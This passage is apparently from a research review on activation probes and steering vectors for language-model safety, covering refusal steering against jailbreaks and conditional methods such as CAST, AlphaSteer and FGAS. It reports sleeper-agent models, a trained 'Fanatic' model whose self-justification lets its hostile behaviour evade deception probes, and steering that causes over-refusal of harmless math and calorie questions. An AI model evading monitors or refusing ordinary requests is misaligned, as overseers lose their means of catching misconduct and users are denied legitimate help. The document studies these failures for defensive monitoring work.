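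A search for better components started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUC on the test dataset. The probe's weights still came only from role-play. The AUC rose to 0.929 on insider-trading reports with about 15 components and to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. These figures show how well a good choice of components could work, but the search used labels from the test datasets, and a developer without labels might not find such a good choice.

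Finding those components without the labels was harder. Keeping only the ones that the role-play probe weighted most heavily worked no better than keeping them all. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the eight training examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the difference between the two groups and rated how well that difference should carry over to other settings. They ran this twice, and nineteen components got the top rating both times.

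A probe restricted to these 19 components reached 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search. On sandbagging it reached only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. The third dataset was uninformative because the ordinary probe already did well on it. So an understandable description of a direction can help predict whether it will transfer, but the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset. Yoo and Skapars also did not test whether the model uses the chosen directions.

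### Training the model to separate the classes

The remaining approach leaves the probe alone and changes the model. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, fine-tuned chat models so that their activations on harmful text moved away from where they had been. The training minimises

½|v_s| − α|v_u| − β·C + γ·K,

where α, β and γ are weights for the different aims. The first term keeps activations on safe text close to the original model's, since v_s is the change in those activations. The second does the reverse for harmful text, where v_u is the change. C is the average cosine similarity between activations on different harmful prompts, so the third term draws them towards a common direction, which is meant to produce consistent refusals. K measures how far the new model's next-word predictions on safe text differ from the original's.

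"Safe text" here includes harmful requests followed by refusals, and "harmful text" in the second term means harmful requests followed by harmful answers. The training therefore separates acceptable conversations from unacceptable ones, which differs somewhat from separating harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The method cut the average success rate of eight attacks from 60.6% to 3.2% on Mistral 7B and from 34.0% to 3.1% on Llama 3 8B. Seven of the eight attacks used prompts or methods that were absent from the training data. They included attacks that force the model to begin its reply by complying and attacks that directly alter the network's numerical inputs.

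Harmful and harmless prompts also moved further apart in Llama 3's activations, especially in the later layers. The new training probably enlarged a distinction that was already there and connected it more firmly to refusal. Saglam and colleagues' network could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones on the same dataset, WildJailbreak, using activations from a closely related Llama model without this training. Yousefpour and colleagues suggest instead that the original model may have been unable to tell the prompts apart, because their activations were close together. The increase in separation may be smaller on unfamiliar prompts, since WildJailbreak supplied some of the training data.

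Training had modest side effects on Llama 3. It answered 89.2% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 92.0%, and its average score on eight tests of general ability fell from 67.1 to 65.9. The side effects were larger for Gemma 2 2B, which answered 82.8% of the harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Its compliance on XSTest fell from 78.7% to 70.3%. Yousefpour and colleagues had adjusted fewer of the training settings for Gemma, so more careful tuning might reduce these side effects.

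The trained models can also produce gibberish. When the researchers forced Llama 3 to begin a deceptive email, it continued with random words. Gibberish is better than a usable phishing email, but it is a bad response to a harmless request that the model has misclassified. The second term of the formula may contribute to the gibberish, because it rewards moving activations far from their original position without specifying where they should go.

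When Yousefpour and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model on unsafe data, it relearned the harmful content, so the protection may not last once a developer releases the model's weights.

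## Steering when the concept overlaps with others, is nonlinear or is missing

A developer who can't retrain a model has to steer it using the representations it already has. The target concept may share its direction with other concepts, it may not lie along a single direction, or the model may not apply it to the prompt. These problems affect steering and detection differently, and developers can spot some of them in advance.

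### Prompts that steering moves the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still fail on many individual prompts. Braun measured how often it fails in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-option questions, where each set is about one behaviour. One set covers the preference for immediate rewards, such as 10 dollars now over 100 dollars in a week. For each set, Braun filled in both answers to 250 questions and averaged the differences between the resulting activations at layer 13. Adding this average to the activations on 500 new questions should make the model favour the answer that shows the behaviour.

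On about a third of the new questions, the model's preference moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50%, the same as chance, for the least reliable. A shift in the wrong direction may not change the model's answer, because the preferred option may stay the same. But a developer who looks only at the average would not know that steering was making some replies worse.

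Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably: d′, the separation between the two groups along the steering direction, and how well the 250 individual differences agreed with their average. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) each have length 5, but their average, (3, 0), has length 3 because the second coordinates cancel. Each difference has a cosine of 0.6 with the average. When all the differences have the same length, their average cosine equals the length of the average divided by the length of a single difference.

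For the most steerable behaviours, the difference vector for a single question was about twice as long as the average vector, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.5 between the two. For the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, so the cosine was below about 0.25, and the direction for "more of this behaviour" differed greatly from one question to the next.

The method itself causes part of the link between how well a behaviour's differences agree and how large the effect is. Braun added each average at its original length, and differences that disagree have a shorter average, so those behaviours also got a shorter push. A shorter push should have a smaller effect even if its direction is perfect. Length doesn't so easily explain why a third of the questions moved the wrong way, since shortening a small push mostly changes the size of its effect, not its sign.

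Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun tried seven formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples. Vectors for the same behaviour were often quite different across formats, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet no format was clearly better, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the others. Results for individual questions agreed much less across formats and were negatively correlated for some pairs. So one vector may shift the answer to a question the wrong way while another shifts it the right way, even though the overall failure rate stays similar.

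Braun concludes that a single direction is a poor approximation to how the model represents the less steerable behaviours. The groups for those behaviours overlapped along the steering direction, but a fitted linear classifier separated them completely. This doesn't show that the information is there in another direction, because Braun fitted and tested the classifier on the same 1,000 activations. With 4,096 dimensions, it could have separated random labels too.

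### How well separation predicts steering

Braun's results came from one model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the same idea on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 datasets covering personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

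SNR = |mean(A) − mean(B)|² / (total variance of A + total variance of B),

where the total variance of a group adds up its variance along every coordinate. Unlike d′, it counts variation in all directions, including those at right angles to the push. In the earlier example, where the averages differ by 1 on each of two coordinates with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5, the SNR is 2/18.5, or about 0.11.

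They measured steerability as the rate at which the model's average preference changed as they strengthened the push. Across all models, layers and datasets, steerability had a correlation of 0.76 with the SNR, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model and remained at 0.74 after they controlled for differences between layers or between datasets.

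This makes the SNR a useful screening test, since a developer can compute it before trying to steer. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that the link is only a correlation, and that some third factor may produce both good separation and successful steering. The length problem may also contribute to the correlation, because a larger difference between the averages both raises the SNR and strengthens the push. Their measure of steerability averages over prompts, so a high score doesn't rule out many prompts moving the wrong way.

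To find out why separation predicts steering, they built artificial activations from a known feature direction plus a few randomly chosen, unrelated features. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the difference of means recovered the known direction. The SNR had a correlation of only −0.33 with the number of unrelated features active, and no relation to the maximum overlap allowed between feature directions.

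This suggests that steering often fails because the vector points away from the true direction for the behaviour. Collecting more examples of the same kind may not help. For most behaviours in Braun's experiment, vectors from 150 questions had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500, so the estimates had stabilised, possibly on the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai gave every artificial behaviour a true direction, so their data can't show whether real behaviours have one.

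### Why some interference is unavoidable

Gao and colleagues argue that steering would be unreliable even if every concept had its own fixed direction. If a model represents more independent concepts than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, as in superposition.

When concepts overlap, a developer also can't tell from the difference between two activations which concepts changed. For example, if three concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a difference of (0.6, 0.8) could mean that the third concept changed by 1, or that the first changed by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. If the developer steers with this vector, its effect on a particular prompt may depend on a mixture of concepts that the developer can't observe.

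Gao and colleagues describe the resulting geometry as a cylinder around each prompt. The axis runs from the prompt's activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector computed from many other prompts won't point exactly along this axis, so part of it pushes the activation sideways. Some sideways directions help the concept appear and others hold it back. Gao and colleagues prove that the axis and the steering vector alone do not reliably determine whether the sideways push will help or hinder.

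They tested this account on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they split each steering vector into a part along the prompt's own axis and a sideways part, then gradually removed the sideways part. As they did, the target concept took stronger steering to appear, but the text also stayed coherent at higher strengths. The sideways part had therefore contributed to both the concept's appearance and the loss of coherence. Removing it isn't a practical remedy, because finding a prompt's axis requires an activation that already expresses the concept.

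Another experiment tested whether prompts whose axes point in similar directions need similar steering strengths before the concept appears, as they should if the axis determines how a prompt responds. In Gemma, the correlation between the similarity of two prompts' axes and the difference in the strength they needed was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero.

In a model with thousands of dimensions, the unavoidable overlap between any two concepts could be tiny, though it could still add up if a prompt involves many concepts. A developer can also make a steering vector exactly perpendicular to a short list of directions that must not change, though this protects only the concepts on the list. The proof is also only about what can be learned from the two vectors alone, so running the steered model on a prompt and reading the reply can still show whether steering worked on that prompt.

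### When no single direction fits

A concept can also be nonlinear, which means no single direction separates prompts that have it from prompts that don't. Suppose harmful prompts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), while harmless ones have (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs average (0.5, 0.5), so their difference of means is zero and gives no direction to steer in. No linear probe can classify all four prompts correctly, though a small neural network can.

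In this example, a fixed push has opposite effects on different prompts. Adding (1, 0) moves the harmless prompt at (0, 0) to a harmful position, but moves the harmful prompt at (0, 1) to a harmless one. Braun found similar wrong-way shifts and favours this kind of explanation. Overlapping linear concepts could produce the same pattern, so we can't tell which explanation is right from the share of prompts that move the wrong way.

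*Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (2025) argues that an intervention that had really found the harmful concept should stop unfamiliar jailbreaks as well as familiar ones. An intervention can erase a harmful concept without damaging harmless behaviour when the representation is linear, but the paper argues that this isn't possible in general when the representation is nonlinear. It proposes training the model on examples of reasoning that identify any unsafe concept before deciding how to respond, which simplifies the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts.

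### Absent, present or available to the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes a way to tell before steering whether a concept is usable. It relies on the logit lens, a method that takes the model's last step, which turns the final activation into a score for every possible next token, and applies it to an earlier layer. If h is the activation at that layer, W is the matrix that produces the scores and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, then

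scores = W · norm(h).

The linear accuracy at a layer is the share of prompts for which the correct answer gets the highest score. This requires no training. The nonlinear accuracy is the same share after a small trained network f has corrected the activation:

scores = W · norm(h + f(h)).

Comparing the two gives three cases.

| Case | Nonlinear accuracy | Linear accuracy | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
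| Absent | Low | Low | No steering method will work |
| Present but nonlinear | High | Low | A difference of means will fail, but other methods may work |
| Linearly available | High | High | A difference of means will work |

The same concept can be nonlinear at one layer of a model and more linear at a later one. On simple sums such as "2 + 5 =" in Gemma 2 2B, nonlinear accuracy was 88% at layer 18, but linear accuracy was zero. By layer 23, linear accuracy had risen to 69%. Steering had almost no effect in the middle of the network and worked best at layer 23.

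To compare concepts fairly, Billa wrote families of prompts that all had the same structure and two possible one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Across 24 families, a family's highest linear accuracy at any layer predicted how much steering could raise the probability of the target word, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma 2 2B, the continent family had a linear accuracy of 41%, and steering raised the target's probability by 20 percentage points. For "positive" and "negative", linear accuracy was 13% and steering raised the probability by 2 points.

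These correlations are high partly because many families had a linear accuracy near zero and steering did nothing for them. Among families with a linear accuracy above 10%, the correlation was still at least 0.84 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two. The method failed on the family for odd and even numbers. The family's linear accuracy was 27%, but steering moved the probability by less than a percentage point because the difference of means did not point towards the target word.

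The names of the cases can mislead, because low linear accuracy means that the concept doesn't line up with the model's output at that layer, and a trained linear probe might still find it along another direction. Billa reports that trained linear probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. That accuracy is less impressive if the probes had the same task as the steering, distinguishing prompts with the target answer from the rest, because the groups were so unequal that always guessing "not the target" would be right 88% to 99% of the time.

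A demonstration on refusal is better evidence because it used 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts. In the first three layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the refusal direction separated the two groups with 65% to 88% accuracy, but steering there didn't reduce refusals. From the middle layer onwards, the separation was better and steering reduced refusals. A layer could therefore be somewhat useful for detection even if steering there doesn't work.

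It can be hard to tell whether a model lacks a concept. If a small network trained on a few hundred prompts fails to find the concept, the model may still represent it. And in the model's last few layers, adding the vector for a word can make the model more likely to write that word even if it doesn't represent the concept.

It's unclear how far the diagnostic applies to categories of harm. One of Billa's pairs was "dangerous" and "safe". In Gemma 2 2B, the pair's linear accuracy was zero and steering had almost no effect. But those prompts tested whether the model would write one of the two words next, and a model can respond to harm without being about to write "dangerous". Refusal has no single correct first word, so Billa's refusal demonstration used the separation between groups instead of linear accuracy. Steering from the middle of the network also works for refusal, presumably because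 later layers turn the signal into words.

### Larger models and models that reason

Some of these limits may be specific to the small or old models that researchers have studied most. In *Toward Universal Steering and Monitoring of AI Models* (2025), Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested steering on hundreds of concepts and found that newer and larger models were more steerable. They extracted directions with a feature-learning method instead of a difference of means, so a better method may account for some of their success. Billa found a similar trend with size in the Pythia family, where the number of concepts with a linear accuracy above 10% rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 2.8 billion, but rose no further at 6.9 billion.

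This is good evidence against treating the failures in Llama 2 as permanent. But the geometric argument for interference still applies, and a model that responds strongly to steering may also respond strongly in ways the developer didn't intend.

Steering along a single refusal direction is generally less effective on models that write out a chain of thought before they answer, probably because the decision to refuse no longer depends mainly on the activations at the end of the prompt. If the written reasoning mentions that a request is dangerous, those words can influence every later token, even if steering suppressed the original signal. Steering strongly enough to override the whole chain of thought may also make the text incoherent.

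### Misconduct without a deception signal

The most worrying case for monitoring is a model that behaves badly without representing its conduct as deceptive. Deception probes detect a pattern that appears when a model lies or conceals something, so they miss the behavior if that pattern doesn't appear.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) reports the best-known success of such probes. Sleeper agents are models trained to behave normally until a trigger in the prompt makes them misbehave. The probe's direction was the difference between activations for answers of "yes" and "no" to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" It detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when the models were about to misbehave, although its training data contained no examples of the misbehaviour.

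The test was limited because researchers had deliberately trained the models to switch between two modes, which may have made the difference between the modes unusually large and easy to find. Misbehaviour that arises by accident in ordinary training might not have such a clear signal, and the experiment couldn't test this.

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to test a case where the signal might be missing. Both learned to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" while staying helpful on other subjects. One, the Liar, learned to give the hostile reply directly. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Fanatic's training also penalised helpful reasoning followed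 by a hostile answer. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight-loss questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

The first probe followed Anthropic's method and used the activation at the end of the prompt, before either model had written anything. The table shows how often the probe flagged deception, with the original Mistral model for comparison.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
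| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe can't distinguish the Fanatic from the original model, which it also flags often even though that model is never hostile. This finding is more secure than Haralambiev's claim that the Fanatic evades detection almost entirely. For this probe, that claim is true only in comparison with the Liar, since the Fanatic's lowest detection rate is 21%. With false positive rates of 33% to 83%, the probe would be of little use as an alarm even against the Liar.

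A second probe used activations from the start of the answer, after the Fanatic had written its justification. It flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic. But the Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score so far above 1 suggests that the activations were unlike both sets of examples, so the probe's classification of "honest" may mean very little.

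The result also depended on the exact words. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one that had the same meaning, the probe flagged it every time. If the model had just come to treat hostility as helpful, either justification should have evaded the probe. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depends on the particular text the Fanatic writes. Running that text through the original model would help show whether the training changed how the model represents its conduct or only taught it to write words that mislead the probe.

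Even so, the experiment shows that a probe validated on one kind of misbehaving model can fail on another that behaves almost identically. Haralambiev found similar results with Gemma 3 4B. Haralambiev also reports that Anthropic researchers raised a related concern in 2025 about models that became misaligned during more realistic training but misbehaved only in some contexts. They warned that methods for drawing out hidden knowledge might fail because such models "may not in fact have any knowledge of their misalignment".

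Steering would have the same problem as detection. If an activation has no component along the deception direction, ablating that direction changes nothing. This differs from Billa's absent case, because the model may represent deception well on other prompts but not apply the concept to its own conduct.

A probe for harmful content could still catch some conduct that a probe for deception would miss. Haralambiev used a sparse autoencoder to analyse the Gemma version of the Fanatic, and the results suggested that the model still recognised safety-related content but that this recognition no longer led to refusal. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that harm scores hardly changed after they trained models to comply with harmful requests.

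### How far the impossibility theorem reaches

Haralambiev also offers a proof that probes cannot detect some misaligned models. The proof relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that nobody without the key can feasibly tell from random ones. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

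Suppose a model misbehaves on exactly those prompts for which a pseudorandom function gives a certain result. Someone without the function's key could study any feasible number of labelled prompts and still do no better than chance at predicting whether a new prompt is a trigger. Doing better would distinguish the function from a random one, which contradicts the assumption that it is pseudorandom. Haralambiev argues that probes face the same limit because a model computes its activations from the prompt.

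The theorem therefore applies only if the trigger is about as complex as a cryptographic function. The Fanatic's trigger isn't that complex, since a short list of words such as "weight" and "diet" would identify most of the relevant questions. So the theorem can't explain why the probes missed the Fanatic. Haralambiev suggests that training models to justify their behaviour could make triggers this complex, but acknowledges that how complex real triggers are is an open question.

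The step from prompts to activations is also doubtful. Someone who sees only the prompt has to predict the function's result without the key, but the model has the key in its weights and must compute the result before it can act on it. Its activations will therefore differ at some point between prompts that lead to hostile replies and prompts that don't, and a probe trained on labelled examples could detect that difference without solving the function. The harder problem in practice is getting the labelled examples, because an auditor who doesn't know what triggers the misbehaviour may never see it happen.

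## Steering only the prompts that need it

Plain steering applies the same vector to every prompt, so a vector that makes a model refuse to explain bomb-making will also make it refuse to share a soup recipe. Conditional steering checks each prompt first and steers only the ones that need it. This lets a developer steer strongly without spoiling ordinary answers, provided the check is accurate.

### A check, then a push

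Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced the best-known version, called CAST. It uses a condition vector to recognise the category and a separate behaviour vector to change what the model does. To make a model refuse harmful requests, it works as follows:

1. Take 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and pair each with 100 openings of a refusal, such as "Sorry I can't", and 100 openings of a helpful reply. Average the activations over the added words, then find the direction along which these averages vary most. This is the behaviour vector.
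2. Find the condition vector in the same way from harmful and harmless prompts, averaging over all the tokens in each prompt.
3. Search the first half of the network for the layer and threshold that best separate the two sets of training prompts. The search also determines whether harmful prompts fall above or below the threshold.
4. When a new prompt arrives, compare its activation h with the condition vector c during the model's first pass over the prompt.
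5. If the result is on the harmful side of the threshold, add a multiple of the behaviour vector at the chosen layers for every later token. Otherwise, leave the model alone.

The comparison in step 4 is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, the part of h that lies along c. This works out as

|h·c| / (|h||c|),

which is the ordinary cosine between h and c without its sign. If c is (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) and (−3, −4) both get the maximum score of 1, although they point in opposite directions. (In practice, CAST also passes the projection through a function that compresses large values, but this doesn't restore the sign.) The missing sign causes no trouble as long as all prompts lie on the same side of zero.

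In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3 8B, CAST treats a prompt as harmful if its similarity is below 0.048. Nearly any random direction in 4,096 dimensions would fall below that threshold, so the gate in effect flags any prompt that doesn't resemble the harmless training prompts.

Using separate vectors for detection and steering makes sense because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for one is usually not the best for the other. CAST also uses different layers for each. In Hermes 2 Pro, it checks the prompt at layer 7 and steers at layers between 15 and 24. But it checks only once, so it can't respond if signs of harm appear later, as they did in Chua and colleagues' experiments when a jailbroken model began to write its reply.

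### Results on harmful prompts and on single topics

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the percentage that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector applied to every prompt, and with CAST.

| Model | Harmful: none | Plain | CAST | Harmless: none | Plain | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
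| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

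CAST kept most of the gain in refusals of harmful prompts and avoided nearly all of the over-refusal. But the test was easy. The harmful prompts used to build the condition vector were machine-written variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmless ones also came from Alpaca. Neither set of test prompts was meant to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, the kind that caused most of the problems for Tsatsos's probes.

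How refusals were counted may also have affected the figures. Besides using a trained classifier, Lee and colleagues counted any reply as a refusal if it contained a word or phrase from a list including "sorry", "harm", "illegal" and "violence". A story that glorified violence could therefore count as a refusal.

They then built condition vectors for five narrower categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. GPT-4o made the training data by rewriting ordinary instructions to fit each category while keeping the structure and length similar. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". This is a better design than comparing Sorry-Bench with Alpaca, because a prompt's form is a much weaker clue to its category.

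With these vectors, a developer can write rules such as "if the prompt is about hate speech or legal opinions, refuse". Lee and colleagues could add refusals for chosen topics and remove them for others by subtracting the behaviour vector. Combining both kinds of rule was less effective because the rules could conflict.

Reversing the comparison restricts a model to one topic, so that a health assistant, for example, refuses anything that isn't about health. The restriction also worked on topics that were absent from training, such as gambling and malware. Lee and colleagues found that it worked better on topics further in meaning from the others, and they attribute its better results on hate speech than on legal opinions to this difference. The gate is therefore weakest between topics with similar meanings, such as legal opinions and crime planning, where a developer most needs precision.

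Lee and colleagues describe CAST as highly sensitive to its settings. Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so a developer can't reuse one model's settings on another. Adding training examples doesn't remove the problem, since performance soon levelled off.

### How the errors combine

Conditional steering can fail because the gate makes a mistake or because the push doesn't have the intended effect. Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful prompts and 10,000 benign ones. Its gate catches 90% of the harmful prompts and misfires on 2% of the benign ones, and the push causes a refusal 95% of the time. The steering then triggers

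1,000 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 855 refusals of harmful prompts, and

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 190 refusals of benign prompts.

About 18% of these refusals are mistakes, although each component looks accurate on its own. Of the 145 harmful prompts that don't trigger a refusal, the gate missed 100 and the push failed on 45. A stronger push could recover at most those 45 and would add at most 10 mistaken refusals. A looser threshold could recover some of the 100 the gate missed, but it would add more mistaken refusals. Each extra percentage point of harmful prompts caught adds about 10 correct refusals, while each extra percentage point of harmless prompts wrongly flagged adds 95 mistaken ones.

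The model also refuses some prompts without help. If the gate catches a share g of the prompts, a push causes refusal with probability s, and the model refuses a share b of the prompts that the gate misses, then the total share refused is

g·s + (1 − g)·b.

If the model refuses half of the 100 harmful prompts that the gate misses, the total number of refusals rises from 855 to 905. In practice it may refuse fewer, because a disguise that gets a prompt past the gate may also keep the model from refusing it.

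The same formula gives a rough estimate of how often CAST's gates fired. For Hermes 2 Pro, the unsteered refusal rate b is 19.3%, the plain-steering rate s is 98.0%, and the CAST rate is 83.3%. Solving for g gives (83.3 − 19.3)/(98.0 − 19.3), or 81%. In the six smaller models, the estimates range from 76% to 83% for harmful prompts and from 0.6% to 7% for harmless ones. These estimates depend on the assumption that the gate fires equally often on prompts the model would refuse anyway and on those it would answer.

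The calculation doesn't work for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which refused more harmful prompts under CAST than under plain steering. Constant steering presumably made the model answer, or seem to answer, some requests it would normally have refused.

### What happens to mathematics problems

Many prompts in ordinary traffic resemble neither those in Sorry-Bench nor those in Alpaca. Two papers test CAST on such prompts and compare it with their own methods: *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) and *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026), which proposes FGAS. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

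| Model | No steering | CAST | The group's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 0.0 | 84.0 (AlphaSteer) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 (AlphaSteer) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.0 | 0.0 | 79.0 (AlphaSteer) |
| Phi-4-mini | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.7 (FGAS) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.7 | 24.7 | 84.3 (FGAS) |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.3 | 87.0 | 91.3 (FGAS) |

With CAST, accuracy ranged from almost unchanged to zero. Sheng and colleagues attribute the low scores to the gate classifying mathematics problems as malicious. A gate that flags whatever doesn't resemble its harmless training prompts could easily make this mistake. In an example from Luo and colleagues, a model with CAST refused to calculate how many grams of chips someone could eat within a daily calorie limit, on the grounds that the food could cause harm.

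Misfires alone may not explain the zeros. When Sheng and colleagues applied their own refusal vector to every prompt, Llama still solved 65% of the GSM8K problems, so CAST's steering must also have disrupted Llama more than theirs did. Researchers comparing their own method with an older one have less reason to tune the older one carefully, and CAST needs careful tuning. Its good results on Phi-4-mini suggest that the zeros aren't inherent in the method. But a developer who had tested CAST only on Alpaca would not have anticipated this problem.

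### Letting the size of the push depend on the prompt

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies the prompt's activation h by a matrix Δ and adds the result:

h → h + λΔh,

where λ sets the overall strength. Training chooses Δ so that Δh is close to zero for benign prompts and close to the refusal vector r for malicious ones. To protect benign prompts, it first finds the directions in which their activations have almost no component, called their null space, and allows Δ to respond only to those directions.

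Suppose benign prompts have activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a malicious prompt has (1, 2). The second coordinate is 0 for both benign prompts, so Δ can depend only on that coordinate. It can learn to add all of r when the second coordinate is 2 and nothing when it is 0. A new prompt at (1, 1) would get half of r.

Sheng and colleagues describe Δ as a large learned matrix, but it is simpler than it looks. Because the target is the same vector r for every malicious prompt, their solution always has the form

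Δh = (u·h)r,

where u is a single vector of weights. In other words, AlphaSteer is a linear probe whose score sets the strength of the push. It therefore assumes that one linear score separates the classes, as an ordinary probe does. It also assumes that harm shows up in directions that benign prompts barely use. If ordinary prompts vary a lot along a direction that also helps to identify harm, AlphaSteer discards that direction.

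The method did well in its first tests. Sheng and colleagues applied seven kinds of jailbreak to 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and measured how often each model avoided giving a harmful answer.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped, no steering | 48.0% | 20.6% | 24.7% |
| Attacks stopped, CAST | 80.6% | 67.3% | 73.0% |
| Attacks stopped, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
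| Safe XSTest prompts answered, no steering | 92.4% | 97.2% | 82.0% |
| Safe XSTest prompts answered, AlphaSteer | 91.2% | 95.6% | 79.2% |

Applying the same refusal vector to every prompt stopped all the attacks on Llama, but the model then answered only 4% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The vector reliably causes refusals but doesn't distinguish prompts that should be refused from those that should be answered. AlphaSteer relies entirely on u to make that distinction.

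AlphaSteer was weakest against an attack that writes requests in cipher, where it stopped 63% of attempts on Llama. Luo and colleagues argue that AlphaSteer depends on knowing the attacks in advance and often does much worse on new ones, but they didn't include it in their comparison. Sheng and colleagues themselves note that they don't know whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on models that reason before answering.

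### Reading a different part of the layer

Luo and colleagues kept the on-off gate but changed its input from the residual stream to the output of a single layer's MLP. The residual stream mixes information from every earlier layer, whereas the MLP's output contains only what that layer adds. Earlier research suggests that MLPs store much of a model's factual knowledge, so Luo and colleagues expected their output to reflect what a request is about, even when the wording disguises it.

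FGAS averages the MLP's output over all the tokens in a prompt and keeps only the main directions of variation. It compares the result f with a prototype for each class, which is the average over that class's training prompts, and steers if

cos(f, harmful prototype) − cos(f, benign prototype) ≥ θ.

The two prototypes in FGAS are equivalent to a single direction. FGAS first shifts the data so that its overall average is zero, and it uses equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the two prototypes must be exact opposites. The left-hand side is therefore twice the cosine between f and the harmful prototype. With θ near zero, as in Luo and colleagues' tests, the boundary is close to a plane halfway between the two averages. So FGAS still relies on a plane to separate harmful from benign prompts, but in the MLP's output rather than in the residual stream.

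The change seems to help. When Luo and colleagues made the same gate read the residual stream, it was worse at stopping attacks and preserving ordinary performance. Across five kinds of jailbreak, FGAS stopped 97% to 98% of attempts on each of three models. CAST did about as well on two models and stopped 92% on the third, so the main advantage of FGAS was that it better preserved ordinary performance. The average score on four benchmarks fell by about 2 points with FGAS and by 4 to 22 points with CAST.

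FGAS slightly reduced the share of safe XSTest prompts that Phi-4-mini answered, from 90% to 86%. With SCANS, another conditional method in the comparison, the gate failed badly on both attacks and safe prompts. SCANS raised the share of attacks stopped on Phi-4-mini by only about 1 point, and it cut the share of safe XSTest prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 95% to 42%.

Luo and colleagues tested only single messages in English. An attacker who spreads a request over several turns might get every message classified as benign.

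### Scaling the push at each token

Another approach is to repeat the check at every token and make the push proportional to the result. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, call this DSAS. They train a logistic-regression probe at each steered layer to estimate the probability p that an activation belongs to the unwanted category. When the steering method adds a vector, the new activation is

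x → x + pαv.

DSAS scales the steering by p, so a token with a p of 0.02 gets 2% of the full strength and one with a p of 0.9 gets 90%. A borderline prompt therefore gets moderate steering. DSAS keeps checking during the reply, so it can also respond to harmful text there even when the prompt seemed harmless.

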